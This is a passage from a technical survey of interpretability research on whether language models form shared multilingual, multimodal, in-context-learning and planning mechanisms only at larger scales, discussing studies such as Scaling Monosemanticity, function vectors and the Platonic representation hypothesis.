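The alignment became stronger with more training text. Models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes had 39 million parameters, and those trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes had 125 million. Model size changed only between 10 and 100 megabytes, so the increases from 5 to 10 and from 100 to 1,000 megabytes must come from the data.

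Representations of two languages can, however, have similar structure without sharing features. Two separate models cannot share a feature, even if a rotation closely aligns their representations. A large multilingual model could likewise hold English and French copies of the same structure in different directions. The logit lens would then show separate languages and feature overlap would be low, but a rotation would still align the copies. This would fit the separate subspaces that Lim and colleagues describe, but they did not test for it.

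### What a decisive comparison would need

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train at least four or five sizes of one architecture on the same multilingual text, with the same tokeniser and several random seeds for each size. They would also have to save copies throughout training and compare models both after equal amounts of text and at equal loss. They should match loss in each language rather than average loss over the whole corpus, because a larger model might improve most on the less common languages. Varying each language's share of the text would show whether the effect of size depends on how much of that language the model has seen.

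The measurements should include feature overlap at several dictionary sizes, with the number of active features matched, and scores for unrelated texts and untrained models. Applying the logit lens and the rotation test to the same models would help distinguish shared features from separate copies.

Researchers should also repeat the swaps from the antonym experiment at every model size. If features from an English prompt changed a small model's French answer only at unusually high strength, the gradual view would be more plausible. If the swaps failed at every strength in small models, even after longer training on more French, but worked in larger models with the same loss, that would support the capacity view. If the longer training made the swaps work in small models, training would explain the original difference better than size.

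## Whether concept features that respond to both text and images need a large model

A feature that responds to both photographs of dogs and the word "dog" is some evidence of an abstract concept, because the two inputs look nothing alike. Anthropic has found such features in its large models, but they may not depend on scale, since researchers had already found similar ones in a much smaller model with a different training objective.

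A multimodal concept feature is a single feature that represents the same concept in pictures and in words. A convincing example should pass three tests:

- It responds to the concept in both forms, including pictures that look very different from one another.
- It stays mostly inactive on unrelated pictures and texts. A feature for outdoor scenery might respond to a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and to a travel guide, but it does not represent the bridge.
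- Amplifying or removing it changes the output as expected, whether the input is a picture or a text.

### Neurons for people and ideas in CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. They found neurons that each responded to a particular public figure, fictional character or idea. A neuron for a person responded to photographs and drawings of them and to images of their written name. The first such neuron they found responded to Spider-Man and also to the word "spider", so it represents something broader than the character.

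These neurons are in the part of CLIP that processes images, which receives only pixels. They therefore respond to text only as it appears in images, and CLIP had to learn to recognize it. This is a narrower result than finding a feature that responds to both a photograph and typed words in a prompt.

CLIP's ability to read text also makes it easy to fool. It correctly classified a photograph of an apple, but classified the apple as an iPod when someone attached a label with "iPod" written on it. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. It worked both when CLIP chose between written descriptions and when a separate classifier used CLIP's activations. The attack shows that written words can override the rest of the picture, but not that any particular neuron is responsible, because the researchers changed only the image.

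CLIP's image network is a ResNet-50, a design whose standard version has about 25 million parameters. Language models are usually far larger, so multimodal features do not always require a large model.

The training objective probably explains why such a small network has these features. CLIP turns each image into one vector and each caption into another. Training increases the dot product for an image and its own caption and reduces it for mismatched pairs. A photograph of an actor in a Spider-Man costume and a comic cover with the name printed on it are both likely to have captions that mention Spider-Man. Giving the two images similar vectors can lower the loss, so the objective directly rewards connecting a picture with a name. Next-token prediction rewards that connection less directly, and a model trained that way might need to be larger before it forms the connection.

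### A dictionary trained on text that responds to images

The best-known examples in a language model come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used only text to train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in English and several other languages, and also responded to images of the bridge. Features for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure also responded to relevant images.

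This result is more convincing because the dictionary was fitted only to text. If Sonnet represented pictures of the bridge in a direction unrelated to the one for text, the dictionary would not be expected to contain an entry for those pictures. The overlap must therefore come from the model's own activations. But Sonnet accepts images as input and could have learned the connection from training on pictures and text together, so the experiment does not show that a model can recognise images after learning only from text.

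Templeton and colleagues tested how specific these features are by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 text passages per feature matched the feature's description. Passages that strongly activated a feature nearly always matched. Weaker activity was less specific, and the bridge feature responded slightly to other bridges and landmarks. They also showed images that produced high and low activity but did not report similar ratings for them.

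Changing the features' values also changed Sonnet's output. Setting the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value led Sonnet to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Setting the transport feature to five times its maximum led the model to mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Because these experiments used text prompts, they show that the features affect how Sonnet responds to text, but not whether removing the bridge feature would stop it from recognising a photograph of the bridge.

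*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) comes closer to testing this with another kind of model, a text-trained transformer that received images through a separate vision model. Some of the transformer's neurons responded to particular things in the images, and changing their activity could remove those things from the captions it wrote. Text training had therefore produced neurons that a connected vision model could use.

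Neither study compares models of different sizes. Anthropic does not disclose Sonnet's size, and the smaller model that Templeton and colleagues mention is a one-layer transformer from the company's earlier work. Anthropic described that model's features as "rather superficial" compared with Sonnet's. Some responded to capital letters, DNA sequences or surnames in citations. But the one-layer model processed only text, so it could not have had features that respond to images. It differed from Sonnet in depth and training as well as size.

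The examples also don't show how common multimodal features are in Sonnet. The researchers chose features that were easy to interpret, and a dictionary trained on text tends to miss features that respond only to images. Counting the shared features in this dictionary would therefore be a poor way to estimate what proportion of the model's visual features also respond to text.

### Faces drawn in characters and code

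Language models can also process pictures written as text. ASCII art draws with keyboard characters, and SVG code describes an image as a list of shapes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes features that respond to prose about an object and to drawings of it in either format. The company presents this work as preliminary.

The researchers had Claude draw smiley faces in ASCII and SVG, then removed comments and labels that might reveal what the drawings showed. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active at the eyes in both drawings and on prose about eyes in several languages. An @ sign activated it only after enough characters to suggest a head, and an SVG circle only after a larger circle for the face. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the rest of the face, the activity disappeared, so the feature depends on the text before the eyes.

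A more advanced model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had features for eyes, noses and mouths that were active in the ASCII face and in an SVG drawing of a dog. These features could also respond to the wrong part of a drawing or miss a part. When the researchers moved the curves of the dog's mouth away from its eyes in the code, the mouth feature became most active on the dog's red collar. In a dog drawn by a person, no nose feature was active because the nose came before the eyes in the file. When the nose was moved after the eyes, a nose feature became active.

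The researchers then gave Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar one. By searching ordinary sentences, they had found a feature associated with saying "smile". Lowering the feature's activity below normal turned the smile into a frown, and lowering it less gave a straight mouth. Lowering it also produced a frown in the ASCII face. Amplifying a feature for "cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. Because the researchers selected the features from prose and used them to change drawings, this is good evidence that the model uses some of the same features for both.

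The evidence from ASCII and SVG drawings is still weaker evidence about pictures than the Golden Gate Bridge result, because the model receives those drawings as text tokens. A model could learn which shapes make a face without training on photographs, from files that also contain words such as "eye" or "smile".

Anthropic found concept features that respond to both text and images in models "ranging from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5". It did not report how their number, accuracy or effect changes between the models. Haiku 3.5 has these features, so they do not require the company's most advanced model, but there are no results for models small enough to show the size at which they first appear.

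### Looking for a size threshold

A direct test would use several sizes of one vision-language family, with the same dictionary method for each. Researchers would train the dictionaries on text, then measure how often a concept's feature responds to matching pictures and to unrelated ones. They would also remove the feature while the model answered questions about a picture and about a text. None of the studies described here does this, so they leave the claim of a size threshold untested.

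Many open vision-language models combine a language model with a separately trained vision network. If the larger models in a family also have a better vision network or more training on captions, they could have more multimodal features for that reason. A test of the effect of size should therefore use the same vision network and caption data with every size of language model. Training some small models with an additional objective like CLIP's would then show whether that objective can make up for size.

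### Comparing separate vision and language models

There is more evidence about scale on a related question, whether vision models and language models become more alike as they improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that they do. They propose that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world, because pictures and texts both describe it.

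Separate networks cannot share a feature, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network treats as similar. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images whose vectors were closest in a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten closest captions in a language model, then counted how many of the ten belonged to the same images. With *k* neighbours and *n* pairs, the score is

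$$\text{alignment}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k},$$

where *N* is the set of nearest neighbours. If an image and its caption have two of their ten neighbours in common, that pair scores 0.2. Random choices would average about 0.01.

The score rose roughly in a straight line as language models became better at predicting text. The highest score was 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this indicates strong agreement with some noise or mostly different representations. They plotted the score against performance rather than parameter count, so the trend alone does not separate the effect of size from that of better training.

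One proposed explanation is that larger models can represent more solutions, so they are more likely to come close to the best one. This differs from the view that larger models keep the features of smaller ones and add more, because small models could each have found a different imperfect solution.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why pictures and text could lead to the same representation. Consider a model that learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. In the ideal case, the vectors *f* for observations *a* and *b* satisfy

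$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}+c,$$

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together and *c* is a constant. Suppose beaches and surfboards occur together ten times as often as they would by chance. Their dot product should then be log 10 + *c*, or about 2.3 + *c*. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and one description, the frequencies are the same for both, and so are the similarities that the two models should learn.

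In this argument, the data and the objective determine what the models converge on, and size only affects how close they get to it. The argument's assumptions are also unrealistic, since one caption can fit many pictures. A photograph of an eclipse contains details that a caption leaves out, and a sentence about freedom of speech has no obvious picture.

### Correcting for width and depth

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity measures rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. One reason is that larger models tend to use vectors with more dimensions, which have more ways to match by chance when the number of samples is fixed. In the comparison by Huh and colleagues, the widest model had eight dimensions for every image in the sample.

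The other reason is that deeper models allow more comparisons. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Models with 12 and 24 layers give 288 comparisons, while models with 24 and 80 layers give 1,920. The best of 1,920 chance results tends to be higher than the best of 288.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues randomly reassigned the captions to the images many times and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. If 95% of these shuffled scores are no higher than τ, the corrected score is

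$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

for a measure with a maximum of 1. Suppose a narrow model and a wide one both have a raw score of 0.30, but τ is 0.05 for the narrow model and 0.25 for the wide one. Their corrected scores are 0.26 and 0.07.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability:

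| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, which compares the overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which compares overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that models increasingly agree about which inputs are near each other, but not about the overall arrangement or the exact distances. Correlations of 0.39 and 0.45 remain after the correction, so the evidence for overall convergence is much weaker but not gone. Another re-analysis, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), also covers 204 pairs and gradually requires closer agreement on distances. The stricter the requirement, the weaker the relationship between similarity and model capacity.

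The results for video were similar, except that agreement about neighbours rose with the language model's ability only when the video model was one of the two larger versions. Small video models apparently limited the agreement, however good the language model was.

### Agreement about categories but not details

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also question whether vision and language models agree about which items are neighbours. With only 1,024 images, the closest match to a picture of a car may be any other vehicle, because the sample contains nothing closer. In a collection of millions, the vision model might find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices would no longer agree even though both are reasonable.

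When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million pairs, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, which also falls as the collection grows, but the two models share hardly any close neighbours. Comparisons between two vision models or between two language models still gave scores between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collections, so the measure probably does not break down at that scale.

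The result depends on how finely the researchers compare the models. Agreement between vision and language stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten items. In a collection of a million pairs, better language models agreed more with vision under this looser measure, but that trend disappeared with ten neighbours. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original result and the neighbour result that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction probably both reflect agreement about broad categories.

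More detailed captions did not make vision and language models agree as closely as vision models agree with each other. Koepke and colleagues used another AI model to write descriptions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models reached 83 to 92% of the agreement found between vision models on a measure dominated by the main directions of variation, but only 51 to 58% on one that compares the full ranking of similarities.

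Even the broad agreement between language and vision models may not keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, many of them newer. When they measured ability by tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models' agreement fell below the old trend, and guessing their average agreement would have been more accurate than extending the trend line. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or commonsense completion. They used the same few vision models throughout, so they can't rule out further gains from enlarging both kinds of model.

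Training can change the agreement between vision and language models without any change in their size. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP's image networks, which were trained on images with captions, had higher agreement with language models than vision networks trained only on images. This agreement fell after CLIP's networks were further trained to classify images.

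## Whether larger models learn from examples in the prompt by more abstract mechanisms

A model can learn from a prompt by copying what came earlier, or by working out a rule and applying it to something new. Chan and colleagues found that even a transformer with about 600,000 parameters can copy labels from its context, so size may affect how a model learns from a prompt more than whether it does. Researchers have traced several of these mechanisms to particular attention heads and compared some across models of different sizes.

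### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that one copying mechanism, the induction head, plays a major part in in-context learning in both small and large models. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head at a later A makes the model more likely to predict B next.

To continue the sequence A B C A B, a model needs two steps:

1. In one layer, an attention head at each token attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the current position.
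2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final B attends to the position where the stored previous token is B. That position holds C, so the head raises the score of C.

| Position | Token | Previous token, stored in step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |
| 5 | B | A |

The mechanism needs two attention layers because all the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them has written to it. With only one layer, a head at the final B could find the earlier B, but nothing at C would show that it came after B. If a first layer stores that information at C, a head in the second layer can use it to find C.

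*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides these steps into five computations and attributes the sudden appearance of induction heads during training to interactions among those computations. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed that in a simplified two-layer transformer, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length used in training, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long.

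Copying fails on a prompt such as "hot → cold, tall → short, happy →" because the answer, "sad", appears nowhere in the prompt. An induction head at the last arrow would attend to the words that followed the earlier arrows and promote "cold" and "short", which are the right kind of word but incorrect here. To answer correctly, the model has to represent the task of giving an antonym and apply it to "happy".

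### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for such a representation in five models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. For antonyms, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts that contain examples of antonyms. Record each attention head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer reveal the task. Run the model again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
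3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and select the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, the researchers selected 10 of the 448 heads.
4. Add together the average outputs of the selected heads on the antonym prompts.

If *A* is the set of selected heads and *ā* is a head's average output on task *t*, the result is

$$v_t=\sum_{a\in A}\bar a^{\,t}.$$

This is the function vector for the task. The researchers tested it by adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers, while the model processed a new word with either no examples or shuffled examples in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French.

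| Model | No examples | With the vector | Shuffled examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 6% | 58% | 39% | 91% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 7% | 57% | 33% | 91% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8% | 84% | 52% | 97% |

These figures include only questions that the model could answer when given ten normal examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector reproduces. The vector worked equally well in the models with 6 and 20 billion parameters. It worked better in Llama 2, but that model had also trained on more than four times as much text as either of the others.

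The vector does not depend on the layout of the examples. When Todd and colleagues used the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 68% with it.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found something similar with a simpler method. They gave the model a set of examples followed by an unrelated word, such as "Plum", and stored one layer's whole residual stream at the last arrow. They then inserted this vector into a run with the real question and no examples. In seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples in the prompt.

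The inserted vector could override examples in the prompt. In one test, the prompt's examples turned verbs into the past tense, while the vector came from examples that turned them into "-ing" forms. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

Neither group tested a model with fewer than 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites work in which task vectors formed in small transformers trained on synthetic data, so the basic mechanism does not seem to require a large model.

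### Which heads matter as models grow

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. In each model, they selected the top 2% of heads of each kind. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by only 5 to 15% in the others. But heads that scored highly as one kind usually scored fairly highly as the other.

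The researchers then removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found. But in models above 1 billion parameters, removing only the induction heads that were not also top function-vector heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially when the researchers kept the top induction heads.

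The difference in how much the two kinds of head mattered grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, they mattered about equally, but that comparison is imprecise because the model has only 48 attention heads, so the top 2% is a single head. Part of the trend could also come from the larger models' higher starting accuracy. If removing function-vector heads always eliminated 80% of a model's correct answers, accuracy would fall by 16 points in a model that started at 20% and by 48 points in one that started at 60%. Higher starting accuracy would not explain why removing induction heads has so little effect in the larger models.

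In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), removing the top induction heads from models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters hurt performance on Todd and colleagues' tasks more than removing random heads. This seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's conclusion, but the study selected heads by their induction scores alone, and Yin and Steinhardt found the same effect before they separated induction heads from function-vector heads.

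The choice of measure explains another part of the disagreement. Earlier work on induction heads measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, by this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Larger models therefore still use induction heads to predict ordinary text, even if they rely less on them to learn a task from examples.

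Induction heads remain important on tasks that mainly involve repetition. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Without induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. The largest model may have had another way to do part of the task, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

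A model can also get better at learning from examples while its function-vector heads get weaker. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that gained layers during training. It ended with higher induction scores, lower function-vector scores and better results on tasks with a few examples than a standard model. Function-vector scores are therefore not a good general measure of how well a model learns from a prompt.

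### How function-vector heads develop

Like Tigges and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared early in training. In all seven Pythia models, these heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared only at about step 16,000, after roughly 34 billion tokens. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off, while function-vector scores kept increasing until the end of training. They had only eight saved copies of each model, so the exact timing is uncertain.

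Many of the final function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying may be a step towards the more abstract mechanism. They also consider whether these heads perform both functions, with their induction scores falling because their attention becomes more varied. They prefer the first explanation, partly because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores did substantial damage. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so not every head needs to go through a copying stage. Researchers would have to suppress induction heads during training to find out whether copying helps the other function-vector heads develop.

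Because the timing is similar across model sizes, a large model early in training could have induction heads but few function-vector heads. Comparing it with a fully trained small model could make the small model's mechanisms look more abstract.

### Copying meanings instead of tokens

Translation often requires a model to copy a meaning while changing the words. For example, the French for "potatoes" is "pommes de terre", which has a different spelling and number of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found attention heads, which they call concept induction heads, that seem to copy whole words or names in this way.

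To find them, the researchers used words with several tokens, such as "waxwing", which Llama 2 splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They had the model repeat a random sequence that ended with such a word, and looked for heads that raised the probability of "ax" before the model had produced "w". Such a head was probably copying the whole word. These heads usually attend to the last token of a word, whereas ordinary induction heads attend to the next token to copy.

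Removing the concept heads made Llama 2 7B worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy text exactly. When the ordinary induction heads were removed instead, it could still translate but could no longer copy meaningless token sequences. It could copy English words after either removal. When the researchers removed 32 ordinary induction heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it. Llama 3 8B similarly replaced a loop in Python code with a shorter expression for the same operation.

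Concept heads and function-vector heads also play different roles in translation. The researchers took concept-head outputs from a prompt that translated the Spanish for "child" into Italian, and patched them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese for "child". Patching the outputs of function-vector heads between translation prompts changed the output language but not the meaning of the word. The representations that concept heads copy therefore seem to work across languages, like the antonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

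Feucht and colleagues tested four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing ordinary induction heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9B than in the other three. Pythia was trained on less than a sixth as much text as any of the others, which may explain the less clear effects better than the small difference in size.

### Rules with arbitrary symbols

Recognising a pattern in unrelated words is a still more abstract task. Given "lamp river lamp" and "cloud fork cloud", a model should complete "stone glass" with "stone", because the examples follow the rule ABA. If the examples were "lamp river river" and "cloud fork fork", the rule would be ABB and the answer would be "glass".

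Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this task in Llama 3 70B, which answered 95% of such prompts correctly. They identified three successive stages:

- Symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens in each example and represent the third one as "A" or "B", depending on which earlier token it matches.
- Symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of these symbols and predict the next one.
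- Retrieval heads find the token that has this symbol in the unfinished sequence and promote it.

To separate symbols from tokens, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same word played role A in one and role B in the other. Patching the symbol abstraction heads or the symbolic induction heads between the prompts moved the model towards the answer for the other rule. Removing any of the three kinds of head reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero much sooner than removing other heads in the same layers.

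A head's symbolic induction score correlated at 0.82 with its function-vector score but only 0.13 with its ordinary induction score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. However, the representations were not fully abstract, since the first two kinds of head also carried some information about the particular tokens.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small (roughly 117 million parameters) on the same kind of task. These models also developed symbol abstraction heads, but they handled the later stages differently. They stored the two tokens of the unfinished sequence in separate parts of the residual stream and rotated these parts when the rule required it. A search for the three kinds of head found in Llama would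 therefore miss part of the smaller models' mechanism.

Li and Webb tested whether a model relied on abstract roles by replacing the average activation for role A with that for role B, or the reverse. They counted how often the model switched to the answer for the other rule. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, models could solve new sequences, but only 5% of their answers switched, compared with 95% when there were ten rules. Enlarging the vocabulary or training for much longer had a similar effect. Models of the same size could therefore do the original task with or without the abstract mechanism, depending on how they were trained.

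This is good evidence that the mechanism does not require billions of parameters. But these networks had only one task to learn, while a small language model also has to learn grammar, facts and everything else that helps predict text. These could still take up the capacity the mechanism needs and prevent it from forming.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes another mechanism that transfers a rule, in this case "add one to the usual answer". After examples such as 1 + 1 = 3, a few attention heads in late layers add the extra one. These heads do not overlap with function-vector heads, so models evidently have more than one way to represent a rule from the prompt.

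The smallest models known to have these mechanisms differ greatly in size:

| Mechanism | Smallest model in these studies | Tests of smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Transformers with two attention layers | One layer is not enough for the two steps |
| Function-vector heads | Pythia, 70 million parameters | None by Yin and Steinhardt |
| Concept induction heads | Pythia, 6.9 billion | None by Feucht and colleagues |
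| Symbol abstraction heads | GPT-2 Small design, trained only on the task | None by Li and Webb, who kept the size fixed |

### Examples that contradict a word's meaning

Behavioural experiments suggest that larger models are influenced more by examples in the prompt that conflict with what they learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models classification tasks whose examples had swapped labels, such as favourable film reviews labelled "negative". They scored the answers by the original labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below the 50% expected from guessing.

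With 16 examples per label, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90% with normal labels and 23% with swapped ones. PaLM models scored as low as 31% with swapped labels. Small models' scores changed much less and often stayed above 50%. But a large number of parameters is not enough to make a model adopt the swapped labels. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, and its score fell only to about 50%, so it stopped following the usual meanings without adopting the new ones. PaLM models with further training on instructions never scored clearly below 50%, at any size.

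The researchers also replaced the labels with unrelated words, "foo" and "bar". This helps show why small models fail with swapped labels. Suppose the usual meaning of a label adds 2 points to its score, and the examples add *s* points to the label they support:

| Strength of the examples, *s* | With "foo" and "bar" | With swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Guesses | Follows the usual meaning |
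| 1 | Follows the examples | Follows the usual meaning |
| 3 | Follows the examples | Follows the examples |

A model with *s* = 1 can learn from the examples, but its prior knowledge of the labels is stronger. On several tasks, including film reviews, even small models did better than chance with "foo" and "bar" as labels, so they seem to have *s* = 1 on those tasks. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and did much better at 540 billion. The two smaller models may have been unable to learn the rule from the examples, or may have learned it too weakly for the test to detect.

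Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a theoretical explanation for larger models' greater sensitivity to examples. In their simplest case, a one-layer model learns to predict a number from several independent features, given *N* examples. The model's size is the number of features, *r*, that its attention can use. If the features have variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, the best model gives feature *i* the weight

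$$v_i=\frac{N}{(N+1)\lambda_i+\sum_j\lambda_j}\quad\text{for } i\le r,$$

and ignores the rest. A small model thus keeps the features that vary most, while a larger one adds the others.

With 20 examples and variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, the weights are 0.22, 0.76 and 1.90. Random errors in the example labels then cause about twice as much squared error in a model that uses all three features as in one that uses only the first. Using more features lets the larger model pick up more useful information, but also more noise. Shi and colleagues found a similar result for a two-layer model and report that experiments with Llama models agree with their analysis.

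This explains why large models can be more sensitive to random errors in the examples, but it only partly explains the results with swapped labels. Swapping every label creates a consistent new rule rather than noise, and in the one-layer case the labels have no previous meaning for the model to override. The theory also attributes the difference to the number of features a model uses, so it does not depend on larger models having a new kind of mechanism.

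Newer open models still have difficulty with swapped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight examples in the prompt. On film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.5% with normal examples and 47.4% with swapped ones. The lower score is close to that of the largest GPT-3 model, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, although the two experiments used different prompts.

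This is not a strong test of whether small models can follow swapped labels. At least six of the eight models had further training on instructions, and such training made PaLM worse at this task. The prompts also told the model to classify the sentiment of the review, which conflicted with the examples. Scores were still falling as the number of examples grew, and Krishna Kumar used far fewer examples than Jerry Wei and colleagues.

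Training can make up for some of the difference in size. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports on models further trained on examples with arbitrary labels. At every size tested, these models followed swapped labels much better than models trained on ordinary instructions, even though their further training included no swapped labels.

### Absent, weak or outvoted

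A small model that fails to follow a rule in the prompt may lack the abstract mechanism, have a weak version of it, or have one that copying overrides.

The best evidence that small models lack function-vector heads is that function-vector scores were very low in Pythia-70M, which Yin and Steinhardt suggest may be too small for these heads to form. But scores did not rise consistently with size, even though removing the heads had a larger effect in larger models. Llama 2 7B also had low scores, and the highest were in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the width of the attention heads affects the scores, since these two Pythia models have unusually wide heads for their size.

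A more direct test suggests that the smallest models have a weak form of the mechanism. The researchers extracted function vectors from each model and added them to prompts with shuffled examples. This restored most of each model's accuracy with normal examples. The only exception they report is Pythia-2.8B, which has fairly narrow heads. The smallest models therefore seem to have usable function vectors, although they had less accuracy to restore.

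Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads lowered average accuracy across 19 tasks in smaller models and made little difference in larger ones. If copying were overriding the abstract mechanism in small models, removing these heads should instead have improved accuracy on tasks such as antonyms. Copying could still lower accuracy on a few of the tasks, since the result is an average.

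Copying can hide a more abstract mechanism in larger models. Llama 2 7B paraphrased sentences only after Feucht and colleagues removed some of its induction heads, so its normal output did not show that it could also copy by meaning. Removing the same kind of heads from much smaller models would show whether those models have a similar ability.

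## Whether planning ahead appears only in larger models

Unlike copying from a prompt or applying a rule, planning concerns tokens the model has not yet written. It is also the clearest test of whether a model uses information or only holds it, because researchers can change the model's representation of a future word, then check whether that word changes and whether the words before it change too.

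### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. This suggests that it considered possible rhymes in advance, rather than writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

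The "rabbit" features affected more than the last word. They also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote the line differently and usually ended it with "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", the model wrote a line that led to "green". This worked only at the line break. When they inserted a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

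The researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan. The researchers did not compare Haiku with a smaller model on this task, so the result doesn't show whether planning depends on model size.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen based a definition on this kind of evidence. In their terms, a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

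- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce the word later on, and not just as the next token.
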